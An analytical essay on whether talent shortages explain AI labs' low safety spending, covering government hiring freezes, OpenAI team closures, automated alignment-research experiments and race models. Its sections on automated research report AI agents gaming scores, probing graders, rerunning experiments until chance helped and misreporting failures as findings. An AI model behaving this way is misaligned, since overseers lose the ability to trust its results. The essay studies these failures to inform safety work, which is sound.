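A lab could help show whether a shortage of talent explains its low safety spending by publishing how many safety positions it had approved, how many it had filled, and how many people its teams had wanted to hire but had no position for. Many unfilled positions would support the talent explanation, and many people its teams wanted but had no position for would count against it.

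### The American government's testing institute

The best-documented limit on hiring at a named safety organisation is in the US government. In the White House's *Hiring Freeze* (2025), President Trump barred federal agencies on January 20, 2025 from filling vacant civilian posts or creating new ones, with exemptions for national security and public safety. According to the Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group, people with job offers would lose them if they were due to start after February 8, though agencies could ask for permission to reinstate some. The White House's *Ensuring Accountability and Prioritizing Public Safety in Federal Hiring* (2025) continued the restrictions, with exceptions, through October 15.

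The freeze came at a bad time for the US AI Safety Institute, which tested advanced models. It was so new that virtually all its staff were still on probation, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, and probationary staff are easier to dismiss. In February, Axios (2025) reported that the administration was targeting the institute in its mass firings. In March, the institute's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dismissed 73 probationary employees, but none of them were technical staff (Axios, 2025). Predictions that the government would gut the institute seem to have been wrong, at least in that round.

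No public figure shows how many of the institute's posts stayed empty because of the freeze. The administration later renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invited experts to get involved, including through federal hiring. In January 2026, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a congressional hearing that the center could "benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop (2026). By then, NIST as a whole had lost more than 700 positions in a year (CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities*, 2026).

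The body has changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). On September 30, 2026, NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* listed all six of the center's teams as not hiring, including those that test models for cyber and biological dangers. Around the same time, Britain's AI Security Institute was advertising several senior technical jobs.

A shortage of candidates doesn't explain why CAISSI had stopped recruiting. It was advertising no vacancies, so either it had found enough people to fill its posts or the government had chosen to leave some empty. Low pay is a common explanation for the government's difficulties with AI staff, and the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* puts the top of the federal pay scale at around $250,000, far below what companies offer. But if low pay were the obstacle at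 CAISSI, it should have had vacancies it was trying to fill.

The 2025 hiring freeze applied to almost every federal agency, so it is not evidence of how much the government valued safety research in particular. Similarly, a lab's hiring freeze would be evidence of how much it valued safety if the lab froze its safety teams while still recruiting for capability research, but not if it froze all hiring for a few months.

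### The teams OpenAI closed

OpenAI has closed safety teams more than once, which a company short of safety researchers seems unlikely to do. These closures are only limited evidence against a shortage, though, because a company can close a team and keep everyone on the same work.

When the end of Superalignment became public in May 2024, OpenAI said it had begun moving the team's work into its other research "weeks ago" (Axios, *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands*, 2024). That would put the change before the team's two leaders resigned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a critic of OpenAI who had worked on governance there until that April, confirmed part of this account. He said that some of those who remained had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects (Goldman, *Exodus at OpenAI*, 2024).

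The closure of the Mission Alignment team in early 2026 matters less. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* first reported the closure and said that all seven employees had moved to other teams. The team is easy to confuse with Superalignment because of its name, and Gizmodo described it as Superalignment's apparent successor. Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, quoted a company description about keeping AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values".

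Yet Platformer reports that OpenAI created the team to promote its mission of making general AI benefit everyone. Another version of Ropek's story, quoted on the website Ftrain, describes the team's job as communicating that mission to the public and to employees. If that is accurate, the team was not a technical research team, and its closure is hardly evidence about the demand for alignment researchers.

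The most recent case is the disputed closure of OpenAI's Preparedness team, which judged whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the team at the end of July 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). OpenAI denied this, saying that it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, who all reported to its head of safety. Nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams now handle the separate subjects. The team's leader stayed on to study AI systems that improve themselves, and no one appears to have lost a job.

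There are legitimate reasons to merge or split safety teams. Engineers may ignore warnings from a separate department, and The Next Web notes that many security organisations have moved their specialists closer to the people building the product. OpenAI made a similar change in July, when it put safety and research under one vice president. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) counts this as the second such merger in less than two years.

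Frequent reorganisation can still waste scarce researchers' time. If a lab is short of supervisors, it should be reluctant to separate a senior researcher from the juniors who depend on them, or to make that researcher spend months learning a new team's work. But without figures for OpenAI's safety staff before and after each change, outsiders can't tell whether the company reduced its safety effort or only rearranged it.

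### Researchers who left

Departures are stronger evidence than closed teams because the lab loses the person. Kokotajlo told Goldman that OpenAI had had about 30 people working on the long-term safety of general AI, but only about 16 were left by August 2024. He described them as "individually giving up" while the company turned towards products. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record but did not give its own count.

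The count is one former employee's estimate, and he could not speak for everyone who left. But if it is roughly right, OpenAI lost nearly half of a group that would take a long time to replace. Training a beginner to lead a team takes perhaps three to five years, so a lab that believed in a talent shortage should have tried hard to keep these people.

More pay might not have been enough to keep these researchers. Leike had complained about compute and priorities, and Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about the risks of general AI. If these problems drove the departures, the company's own choices made its talent shortage worse. It could then have started immediately to retain researchers by giving them more compute and more freedom to publish.

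When a safety researcher leaves a company, the field loses less if they go on to do safety work elsewhere. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led alignment work there, moved to Anthropic in August 2024. By February 2025 he had left for Thinking Machines Lab, an AI startup run by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati. Lilian Weng, who had led safety at OpenAI, also went there, according to the newsletter Obsolete. Neither of them ended up at an organisation devoted mainly to safety.

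More safety leaders left OpenAI in the summer of 2026. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, along with the head of ethics and the chief futurist. Their exits are harder to interpret because many other executives were leaving too, including the chief revenue officer. One source told Axios that the company was clearing out underperforming leaders. OpenAI also kept Heidecke's position, naming an interim successor and starting a search for a permanent one.

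Another innocent explanation is that labs need fewer safety staff because AI does more of the work. MATS Research reports that some lab teams say their way of working has "completely changed" in three years, and that organisations expect to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years. But a lab can't use both this explanation and the talent shortage to excuse the same small team, because if AI has made extra people unnecessary, the lab is not short of them. This explanation also doesn't account for a lab letting senior people go, since the MATS interviews suggest that experienced engineers get much more out of AI tools than beginners, who often accept bad code without noticing.

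### Rejected applicants

The most common complaint about hiring comes from people who answered the field's appeals for staff and were turned away. Coefficient, for example, rejected most of its 1,500 applicants. A reader commenting on the MATS study asked where juniors could get experience if safety organisations had no room for them.

Employers reply that few applicants can work without close supervision, and that they can't easily tell which ones. In an invented example, 1,000 people apply for a research job and 10 of them could work independently. The employer has a good screening process that passes 9 of those 10 and only 5 percent of the rest. About 50 of the 59 people who pass are still unsuitable, so a hire picked at random from them would be a mistake about 85 percent of the time. If the employer rejected all 59, it could truthfully report a shortage, and nine capable people would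 be right to think they had been wrongly rejected.

Better information about candidates would help a lot. MATS's interviewees wanted fellowship mentors to write standard assessments of each fellow's judgement, speed and independence, because nearly everyone gets a good academic reference. These assessments would cost very little to write, and if they cut the share of unsuitable people who pass from 5 percent to 1 percent, almost half of those who passed would be able to do the job.

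The employer could also run paid trials. If it tried people from the group of 59 in random order, it would need six trials on average to find someone who could work independently. At a salary of $300,000 a year, six four-week trials would cost about $140,000. They would also take three weeks of a senior researcher's time if each person needed five hours of it a week. A more cautious estimate, based on three-month trials, is $450,000 and ten weeks, though some employers think even three months is too short to judge independence.

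For a nonprofit with two senior researchers, that is a lot to spend on one hire, and running the three-month trials one after another would take a year and a half. A frontier lab could afford to run them all at once if it could spare enough senior staff to supervise the candidates. The employers' reply is therefore a good defence for small organisations that reject most applicants, but a weaker one for a rich lab that has never tried this.

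## Can AI systems turn money into safety research?

Trials, fellowships and higher salaries all add researchers slowly, and premise 3 depends on this. Automated safety research, done largely by AI systems, could make the premise false. If an AI system can do a researcher's work, a lab can get more of that work almost immediately by buying only the compute to run more copies.

### Judgement and routine work

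How much this helps depends on which parts of the work AI can do. Suppose every safety project needs 20 hours of judgement and 180 hours of routine work. Judgement covers choosing the question, designing a fair test and deciding whether to believe the result. Routine work covers writing the code and running the experiments. If a team has J hours of judgement and R hours of routine work in a year, then

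projects = the smaller of J/20 and R/180

Suppose a team has 10 senior researchers, who supply all the judgement, and 90 juniors, who do the routine work. If each person works 2,000 hours, the team has 20,000 hours of judgement and 180,000 hours of routine work, enough for 1,000 projects.

If AI can do all the routine work at almost no cost, R grows as large as the lab likes, but J/20 is still 1,000, so the team still finishes 1,000 projects. The lab saves the juniors' salaries but gets no extra safety research. AI would help a team with only 45 juniors, raising its output from 500 projects to 1,000, but no further.

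If AI can also supply the judgement, the cap disappears. An Anthropic experiment described below cost $22 per hour of research. At that rate, a 200-hour project costs $4,400, and $100 million would pay for about 23,000 projects. Many would overlap and some would have to wait for others, but the lab would not need to hire anyone.

| What AI does | Human judgement per project | Projects a year |
|---|---|---|
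| Nothing | 20 hours | 1,000 |
| All the routine work | 20 hours | 1,000 |
| All the routine work, but people need longer to check it | 30 hours | 667 |
| All the routine work and three-quarters of the judgement | 5 hours | 4,000 |
| Everything | none | as many as compute allows |

Once routine work is nearly free, output depends only on how many human hours each project still needs.

Under this strict formula, no amount of routine work can make up for missing judgement. In a milder version, output grows with the square root of J × R, so a hundredfold increase in routine work gives ten times the output with the same ten seniors. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) argues along the milder lines, suggesting that enough cheap experiments might compensate for a lack of research taste. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), a study of how academic scientists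 use ChatGPT, gives the stricter warning that speeding up some research tasks may do little if other essential tasks remain bottlenecked. The scientists in the study followed up on the AI's output after about a third of requests, and did so more often when the task needed more expertise.

### Nine agents and two researchers

In 2025 AI systems were already doing parts of alignment work. For example, Petri, an automated auditing tool from that year, tests a model in invented scenarios to see whether it misbehaves. The 2026 experiments went further and let AI agents choose their own methods.

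In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues set nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work on a small version of a central alignment problem, how people could supervise AI more capable than themselves. A weak model stood in for the people and a stronger one for the advanced AI. The copies of Claude had to train the strong model using only the weak model's unreliable answers. A score of 0 meant that the strong model did no better than the weak one, and 1 meant that it did as well as if it had been trained on correct answers.

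Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days. They worked for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000, including the computing for their experiments. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days at $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic paid people in a later study, their week cost about $17,000, slightly less than the agents. But a lab can start nine more agents the same afternoon.

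The 0.97 probably overstates the agents' success. They could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they could use the final test for feedback. On data from other subjects, their best method scored 0.94 in mathematics but 0.47 in coding, and the second-best made coding results worse. Wen and colleagues also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The method had scored 0.78 in the experiment, but in production it gained half a point, too little to distinguish from noise. They suspect their quick setup was the reason.

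The agents also cheated. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, and had the strong model pick that answer and ignore its teacher. Others changed single answers and used the change in score to work out which were correct. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries, but they had not predicted the tricks, and a lab running thousands of such projects would need people to look for new ones.

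### Ten failures with a score attached

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents a task closer to a lab's everyday safety work. They picked ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, agreeing with a user's false beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each one, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents spent up to 48 hours inventing ways to train the behaviour out of a small model. An automatic check rejected any method that noticeably damaged the model's general abilities.

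In all ten cases, the top method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years of experience in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and their ideas covered seven of the ten behaviours. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap between the model's starting score and a perfect score, while the human researchers closed 20 percent. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding the cost of the chips used to train the models.

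The test favored the agents because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and do not treat the result as a direct comparison.

Another of their experiments is more relevant to the ten seniors in the example. In 30 runs the agents started from a human researcher's idea, and in another 30 they chose their own direction. Both sets did about equally well, so human judgement about what to try had no detectable benefit on these problems. But the agents replaced only part of the human judgement, because people had already decided which behaviours mattered and had built and checked the tests.

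In a smaller trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 percent on an automated audit of the ten behaviours, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. That is impressive for 2,400 training examples, though the audit covered only the behaviours the agent was trying to fix.

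Monitoring found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods the agents tried. In most of the 39, the agent resubmitted the same model in case it scored higher by chance. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents were not trying hard to evade detection, and that more determined agents might.

### Research without a score

The results are much weaker on tasks where success can't be reduced to a number. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six recent models on Epoch AI's own work in November. None met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent of that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a problem if they might have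 to judge research.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment from an earlier round in which GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22 percent of the runs returned nothing. Astra then reported those failures as a key finding about the models. A supervisor who read only the summary might well have believed it.

Epoch has also tested whether models can invent a new training technique. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave two models 3,000 hours of chip time each and asked for a technique as good as one in a recent paper that neither model had seen. This was capability research, but an agent looking for a new alignment method would need similar skills. After an adjustment for speed, the better model achieved 15 percent of the recent paper's gains. Both models reran near-identical experiments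 until chance produced a better number, then played this down or left it out of their write-ups. Owen and Bye concluded that people would have to check everything carefully.

These weaknesses may not last long. The best average in Epoch's October round was 65 percent, so if the two rounds are comparable, the leading score rose by 17 points within weeks. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found that the newest models design better political science studies than those a leading scholar has published, but mostly fail to choose better questions. According to broader analyses they cite, AI's taste in experiments has doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeds that of human experts. For late 2026, the second row of the table fairly describes open-ended alignment research, and something near the fourth row describes work on failures that already have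 good tests.

### Carlsmith on evaluation

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith expected this kind of divide in an essay on automating alignment research. He separates tasks where progress means raising a measured number, work that resembles normal science, and conceptual work that people can check only by thinking about it. He is optimistic about automating alignment research that experiments or formal proofs can test, because people have a good record of evaluating normal science. Resolution's plan to use AI for theoretical work relies partly on the same hope.

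Conceptual alignment research worries him more. Human experts already disagree about which of it is good. Researchers at least have reason to think that a colleague who writes a doubtful argument was trying to get it right. They can be less confident of this with an AI system, which may have learned to produce whatever its evaluators approve of, or may be deliberately working against them.

Carlsmith proposes automating the testable work first and using it to find better ways to evaluate the rest. For example, agents could run thousands of experiments to test whether a proposed oversight method catches planted errors. He thinks there is "a real shot" at doing this safely. He also lists too little compute, money and staff among the ways it could fail, and calls such practical failures extremely serious. So he treats the difficulty of evaluation as a reason to work harder on it, and that difficulty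 doesn't justify a small budget.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute are more pessimistic. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated research could persuade a lab that a dangerous model is safe even if no AI system deliberately sabotages anything. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that people notice. Copies of the same model also tend to make the same mistakes, so a large body of evidence may be much weaker than it looks.

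Suppose a lab runs ten safety tests, each of which would miss a dangerous model 30 percent of the time. If the tests are independent, all ten will miss it about six times in a million. But if there is a 5 percent chance that all ten share a blind spot, the lab will miss the model at least 5 percent of the time, and a hundred more tests of the same kind would not bring that below 5 percent. A lab can easily buy more tests, but independent ones are harder to get. It could use models from different developers, or pay people to attack the conclusions without AI help, but both cost more than running another thousand copies of the same model.

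In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment can't rely on this, because a mistake may not come to light until a lab releases a misaligned model. This is a serious reason not to simply trust the results of automated research, whether a lab spends a billion dollars on it or very little.

### Do people become more valuable?

The managers and researchers MATS Research interviewed in late 2025 mostly expected automation to make capable people more important. MATS concluded that automation may raise the standard people must meet to contribute, because someone has to judge the design and validity of work that AI produces. Most of the technical organisations expected people who create entirely new lines of research to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over running experiments day to day.

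This follows from the formula when R becomes cheap and J does not. The shortage of supervisors would then get worse before it got better, since each senior researcher would have far more output to check. Juniors have also traditionally developed judgement by doing routine work, so a lab that gives all of it to AI may produce fewer seniors later. Juniors could learn by checking agents' work instead, if the lab gives them time with someone who can tell them what they missed.

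The interviews took place before either Anthropic experiment. The finding that human ideas gave agents no advantage suggests that AI may automate some of the skills the interviewees expected to stay scarce. Designing trustworthy tests is not yet automated, and Wen and colleagues think it is becoming the main bottleneck.

### An argument that capability is not the obstacle

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), challenges the hope that better models will solve the problem by themselves. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* attacks what it calls the "big" claim about automated alignment research, which has two parts:

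1. A lack of capability is what limits alignment research.
2. Alignment research will therefore speed up as AI improves, keeping pace with the danger.

Some researchers and forecasters have concluded from this claim that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months. The paper rejects the first part of the claim, arguing that useful progress depends on building institutional capacity and that structural barriers are the main bottleneck. If so, the second part also fails, because a better model increases the danger whether or not anyone has built an organisation that can use it for safety. A lab that was counting on the critical period could then reach it with very capable models but nobody ready to direct them.

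OpenAI's Superalignment team, for example, had managers who refused it chips, and a more capable model would not have helped with that. But the title goes too far as a description of late 2026. Epoch's models failed to invent a training technique even though they had the chips and the time, so capability is still a bottleneck. Institutional and capability limits can hold back the same project, and a lab can start working on the institutional ones without waiting for a better model.

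The paper partly supports premise 3, because building institutions takes time as well as money. But this is also a reason not to delay. If a lab needs two years to learn how to run and check automated research, and expects the critical period to begin in one year, it is already late.

### What a lab should buy in late 2026

A talent shortage is now a weak excuse for spending little on failures that already have good tests. At $22 an hour, $100 million buys about 4.5 million agent-hours, roughly what 2,300 people work in a year. The $100 million is less than 0.1 percent of the cash Anthropic had on hand. An agent's hour is not worth the same as a person's, and agents may run out of useful things to try, but a lab with measurable problems left to fix can still assign agents to them.

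The need for human judgement limits how fast the lab can spend this money well. The same $100 million would pay for about 5,500 projects the size of the nine-agent experiment. If each needed 40 hours of a senior researcher's time to design the test and check for cheating, the lab would need 111 senior researchers for a year. The 40 hours is a guess, but even at 10 hours the lab would need 28. So the lab should also fund people to build tests and review results when it funds agents, and it may have to move some of those people from capability research.

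Automation gives a lab another reason to delay spending, beyond the general case for waiting for better models. If the cost of automated research halves every six months, $100 million will buy four times as much a year from now as it does today. A lab would be sensible to postpone large, routine programmes that can wait, especially in areas where today's agents produce findings that nobody can trust.

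This reasoning does not apply to trustworthy tests, monitoring for cheating and experienced reviewers, which make later spending useful and must be in place before the cheap research arrives. Carlsmith adds that AI systems are generally better at tasks that people have worked hard to make them good at, and that alignment is short of examples and experts to learn from. A lab can pay now both for these safeguards and for work to make AI systems better at alignment research.

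A lab that plans to spend more on safety later may also be wrong to save the money as cash. Labs buy most of their compute years ahead, and when agents become good enough to do open-ended safety research, they will probably be good enough to do more capability research too. Every team will then want the same chips. The lab should instead reserve a share of its future compute for safety and decide in advance how capable agents must be before it uses that share.

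The share of research compute that a lab gives to safety will matter more than it does today. A team of people can do a lot of safety work with few chips, but when AI agents do the research, compute determines how many of them the team can run. Anthropic gave safety 6 percent of its research compute in one week of July. If a lab with that split used agents equally in all its research, its other research would have nearly 16 times as much automated labour as safety.

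## What a low safety budget says about sincerity

Labs could probably improve safety by spending more, at least on compute and automated research. But a leader who spends too little may still be sincere about the risk estimate they give in public, in the sense that they would give roughly the same figure in private. Some people fail to act on what they sincerely believe, like the many smokers who know that smoking is dangerous.

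### From budget to belief

By Bayes' rule, a low safety budget should reduce an observer's confidence in a leader's sincerity by an amount that depends on how much more often insincere leaders have low budgets than sincere ones do. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

Suppose an observer is 60 percent confident that a leader is sincere, and thinks an insincere leader would have a low safety budget 90 percent of the time. Of 100 such leaders, 60 would be sincere and 40 insincere, and 36 of the insincere ones would have low budgets. If only 10 percent of the sincere leaders had low budgets, 6 of them would. Only 6 of the 42 leaders with low budgets would then be sincere, so seeing a low budget should lower the observer's confidence to about 14 percent.

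Now suppose talent limits mean that half of sincere leaders would have low budgets. Then 30 of the 66 leaders with low budgets would be sincere, so confidence in such a leader's sincerity falls only to about 45 percent.

| Chance that a sincere leader has a low budget | Confidence in sincerity after seeing one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 14% |
| 30% | 33% |
| 50% | 45% |
| 70% | 54% |
| 90% | 60% |

The talent argument can remove much of the suspicion that a low budget creates, but it doesn't make the budget evidence of sincerity. A low budget would raise confidence in leaders' sincerity above 60 percent only if sincere leaders were more likely than insincere ones to have low budgets, and a shortage of researchers gives no reason to expect that.

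An observer who is unsure whether the limits are real can reach the 50 percent figure. If sincere leaders have low budgets 90 percent of the time when the limits apply and 10 percent when they don't, then an even chance that the limits apply gives 50 percent. Someone who thinks automation and spare compute have cut that chance to one in four should use 30 percent instead, which leaves them 33 percent confident that the leaders are sincere.

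The calculation also assumes that the budget is low. If Anthropic's safety compute costs $0.7 billion to $1 billion a year, as the one weekly share it has published roughly suggests, some observers won't consider the budget low.

### Losses that fall on other people

Talent limits are only one reason a sincere leader might spend little on safety. Another is that the company would bear only part of the loss if its AI caused harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this as a market failure in which companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source.

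Suppose, in the earlier toy model, that Anthropic's owners count only the loss of the $1.5 trillion the company was worth when it listed. At 25 percent odds, with half the risk removable and k at $1 billion, their best budget is $5.2 billion, compared with about $13 billion when the loss covers every American life. If returns instead follow the logarithmic curve, the best budget is $5.4 billion for the owners and about $12 trillion for the country.

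The gap between private and social loss can explain why a lab spends far less on safety than society would want, especially if returns diminish slowly, but it doesn't explain a near-zero budget at a company this valuable. It better explains low budgets in earlier years, when labs were worth less. On the logarithmic curve, the owners of a lab worth $20 billion should spend only about $72 million.

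This explanation also fits companies better than the people who run them. A chief executive who expects extinction stands to lose their own life and family as well as their shares.

If labs spend little on safety because they consider only their own losses, they should spend more when the law makes them pay for more of the harm they cause. Tougher liability would change little if the only cause were a talent shortage. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as wanting new AI laws to leave companies' existing liability intact. Mowshowitz agrees, but thinks liability is not enough because the incentives are misaligned. Nobody could sue after human extinction, so liability can only encourage protection against smaller disasters.

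### Fear of rivals

A leader may also believe that a lab that slows down or moves chips to safety will lose to a less careful competitor. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, adds this contest to his model of AI development. Three labs compete for a commercial prize, and a lab that finishes earlier has a better chance of winning. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three have built.

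In this model, slowing down reduces the probability of catastrophe far more than a bigger safety budget does. The racing labs finish in 18 months, with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. If they all had to follow the pace that maximises their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, and the probability would fall to 4.1 percent. If every lab instead had to give a quarter of its compute to safety while the race continued, the probability would fall only to 53.6 percent.

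Gan also works out how strong the contest has to be for labs to race. At racing speed, another month of delay would cut cumulative hazard by 0.083. Without the contest, a lab would refuse the delay out of impatience and indifference to rivals' losses only if it cut the hazard by less than about 0.0075. The prize for winning has to make up the difference. But Gan chose the contest's strength to make the labs race at the speed he had assumed, so the result can't show that competition drives real labs.

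Economists disagree about whether fear of catastrophe can stop such a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that it can't, because the winner and the loser suffer the same catastrophe. The loss therefore cancels out when each side compares racing with waiting, and both race however large the loss is.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, get a different result. In their model two profit-maximising firms choose how fast to develop, while safety advances at a fixed rate. Danger arises only when the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety. Both firms do better by keeping pace with safety than by racing forever if

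effective hazard ≥ (1 − g) × (α − β)

The effective hazard is the constant rate of disaster that would make racing as unattractive as it is in the model. The speed of safety progress, as a fraction of the firms' top speed, is g, and α − β is the rate at which both firms' profits grow when both race. If profits would grow by 10 percent a year in a race and safety moves at half of top speed, slowing down to match safety lowers growth by 5 percentage points. Both firms then gain from restraint once the effective hazard exceeds about 5 percent a year.

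Two firms may keep racing even when both would gain from restraint, because each may expect the other to go ahead. Of racing and restraint, only racing lasts at low hazard, either can last at intermediate hazard, and only restraint lasts at high hazard.

The two papers differ on whether a lab can lower its own risk by holding back. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leading firm can, because its own progress creates the danger. If a rival would soon cause the same catastrophe anyway, holding back reduces the risk much less.

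Fudenberg and Koh's result limits how far competition can excuse a leader who fears AI but keeps racing. If all the leading firms believed the danger was very high, they would have reason to slow down without a government forcing them. Continued racing would suggest that at least one of them doesn't believe it, or that they can't see what the others are doing. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, as labs do with unreleased models.

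### Safety through who builds first

Some leaders may think the most important safety measure is having a careful company at the front of AI development. On that view, spending on capability research also serves safety, and the official safety budget leaves out most of the safety effort.

Amodei's version is the "Race to the Top", in which a successful company adopts responsible practices and its rivals copy them to attract staff and customers. He denies that this means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He accepts that the strategy works better for the leading company and that being ahead also accelerates the field. Anthropic put it more bluntly in its comment that "you can't do safety from second place", which appears in a list of criticisms by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

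This explanation predicts that a lab with a comfortable lead will use some of it to be more careful. But if a lab never feels far enough ahead to slow down, it will behave just like one that only wants to win.

The table compares what each explanation predicts. More than one can be true of the same lab.

| Why the budget is low | What happens when a good safety researcher applies | What would raise the budget |
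|---|---|---|
| Talent limits | The lab hires them | More supervisors or better ideas |
| The company bears only part of the loss | The lab hires them only if they are worth the cost to its owners | Liability or a legal minimum |
| Rivals would overtake it | The lab may prefer to spend on capability research | A rule that binds every lab |
| Safety depends on who builds first | The lab puts capability first until it is well ahead | A secure lead |
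| The leader doesn't believe the odds | The lab hires them if they help its products or reputation | Pressure from customers or regulators |

### What a talent-limited lab would buy instead

A sincere leader who can't find good safety researchers can still spend money usefully by training new researchers, giving outsiders access to the lab's models, and funding research groups that have their own supervisors. A rich company can afford all of these, and some also bring good publicity, so an insincere leader might do a little of each.

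The lab can also gain time by slowing down its capability research. If it has 100 able safety researchers and no salary will attract another, a year's delay still gives it 100 more person-years of safety research. Delay also helps with serial work, which extra staff can't speed up. So the more firmly a leader believes that people and time are the limits, the more they should be willing to give up for delay.

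Revenue lost by delaying a model release for safety doesn't appear as safety spending. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $7.8 billion every six weeks. If releasing a model six weeks late cost the company 10 percent of its revenue for that time, it would lose about $780 million, roughly what its safety compute may cost in a year.

A lab with a small safety budget could therefore be making a large sacrifice for safety. But a leader who blames a small budget on scarce talent, and still develops new models as fast as possible, is ignoring the remedy that follows from their own explanation, which is to slow development.

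### When delay lowers the risk

Delay is worth paying for only if the lab learns enough in the extra time. Gan's model of risk ceilings gives a condition for this. Suppose a lab stops capability research for a short time, continues its safety research, and then resumes its old path. For each month of the pause, cumulative hazard falls by about

m × A − w

m is the rate at which a month of safety research reduces all later hazard, A is the hazard still ahead, and w is the hazard of using the current model for another month. At the start of Gan's scenario, m is 0.086, A is 1.386 and w is 0.002, so the net reduction in hazard, mA − w, is about 0.117 a month.

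Gan fitted m to the AI Futures Project's judgement, so the saving is not evidence that pauses work. The condition is more useful for finding the least that research would have to achieve for a pause to reduce risk. By the writer's calculation, an early pause in the scenario reduces risk if m is above about 0.0017, which is 2 percent of Gan's value. The threshold is the same for someone who starts at 25 percent odds, because A and w shrink by the same proportion.

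A late pause is much less useful. By month 16 of the 18-month scenario, pausing increases the risk, because the current model is already dangerous and there is little remaining hazard for new knowledge to reduce. This matters for leaders who plan to slow down only once the danger is obvious. But waiting can be right if stronger models make safety research more productive and early findings go out of date. When Gan assumed that research productivity tripled over the period and that half of what researchers learned faded, the best time to start a year-long pause moved to about month 9.

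Slowing down can also raise the risk of catastrophe. If safety research achieves nothing, a slow lab spends longer with each dangerous model and learns nothing from the extra time. In that case, holding capability research to 7.7 percent of compute raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points in the scenario, and making the lab do its research with models 21 months out of date raises it by 16.8 points.

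The implications of the talent defence depend on whether researchers or ideas are scarce. If good researchers make steady progress but a company can't find more of them by spending more, a sincere leader should want delay. If nobody has any useful ideas, a modest delay may not help, and someone who still puts the odds at 25 percent has to ask whether to build the technology at all. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI can't be built safely.

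### What a regulator could promise

Regulators face the same uncertainty about what safety research achieves. Gan considers a government that wants to guarantee that monthly danger stays below about 1.6 percent per company and that no new capability arrives more than 12 months late. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as he assumes, no policy can meet both limits. Allowing longer delays can keep danger below the ceiling, but the delay needed grows quickly as productivity falls. A rule that slows development just enough to meet the ceiling requires 25 months of delay at half the assumed productivity and 52 months at a quarter.

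Under one policy, which Gan calls learn-then-replay, the lab keeps both promises if productivity is at least 69 percent of what he assumes. The lab gives all its compute to safety research for a year, then repeats its original development path a year late. By then its stock of chips has grown, so capability research needs only 12.5 percent of compute instead of 50, and the rest can go to safety. At 69 percent of the assumed productivity, the probability of catastrophe is 8 percent.

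Customers get no service for the first 30 months, so they lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, a cheaper version starts with 7.5 months of learning and leaves an 8 percent risk. Under that version, customers lose 4.1 percent of their service over five years, but about half of it over the first two.

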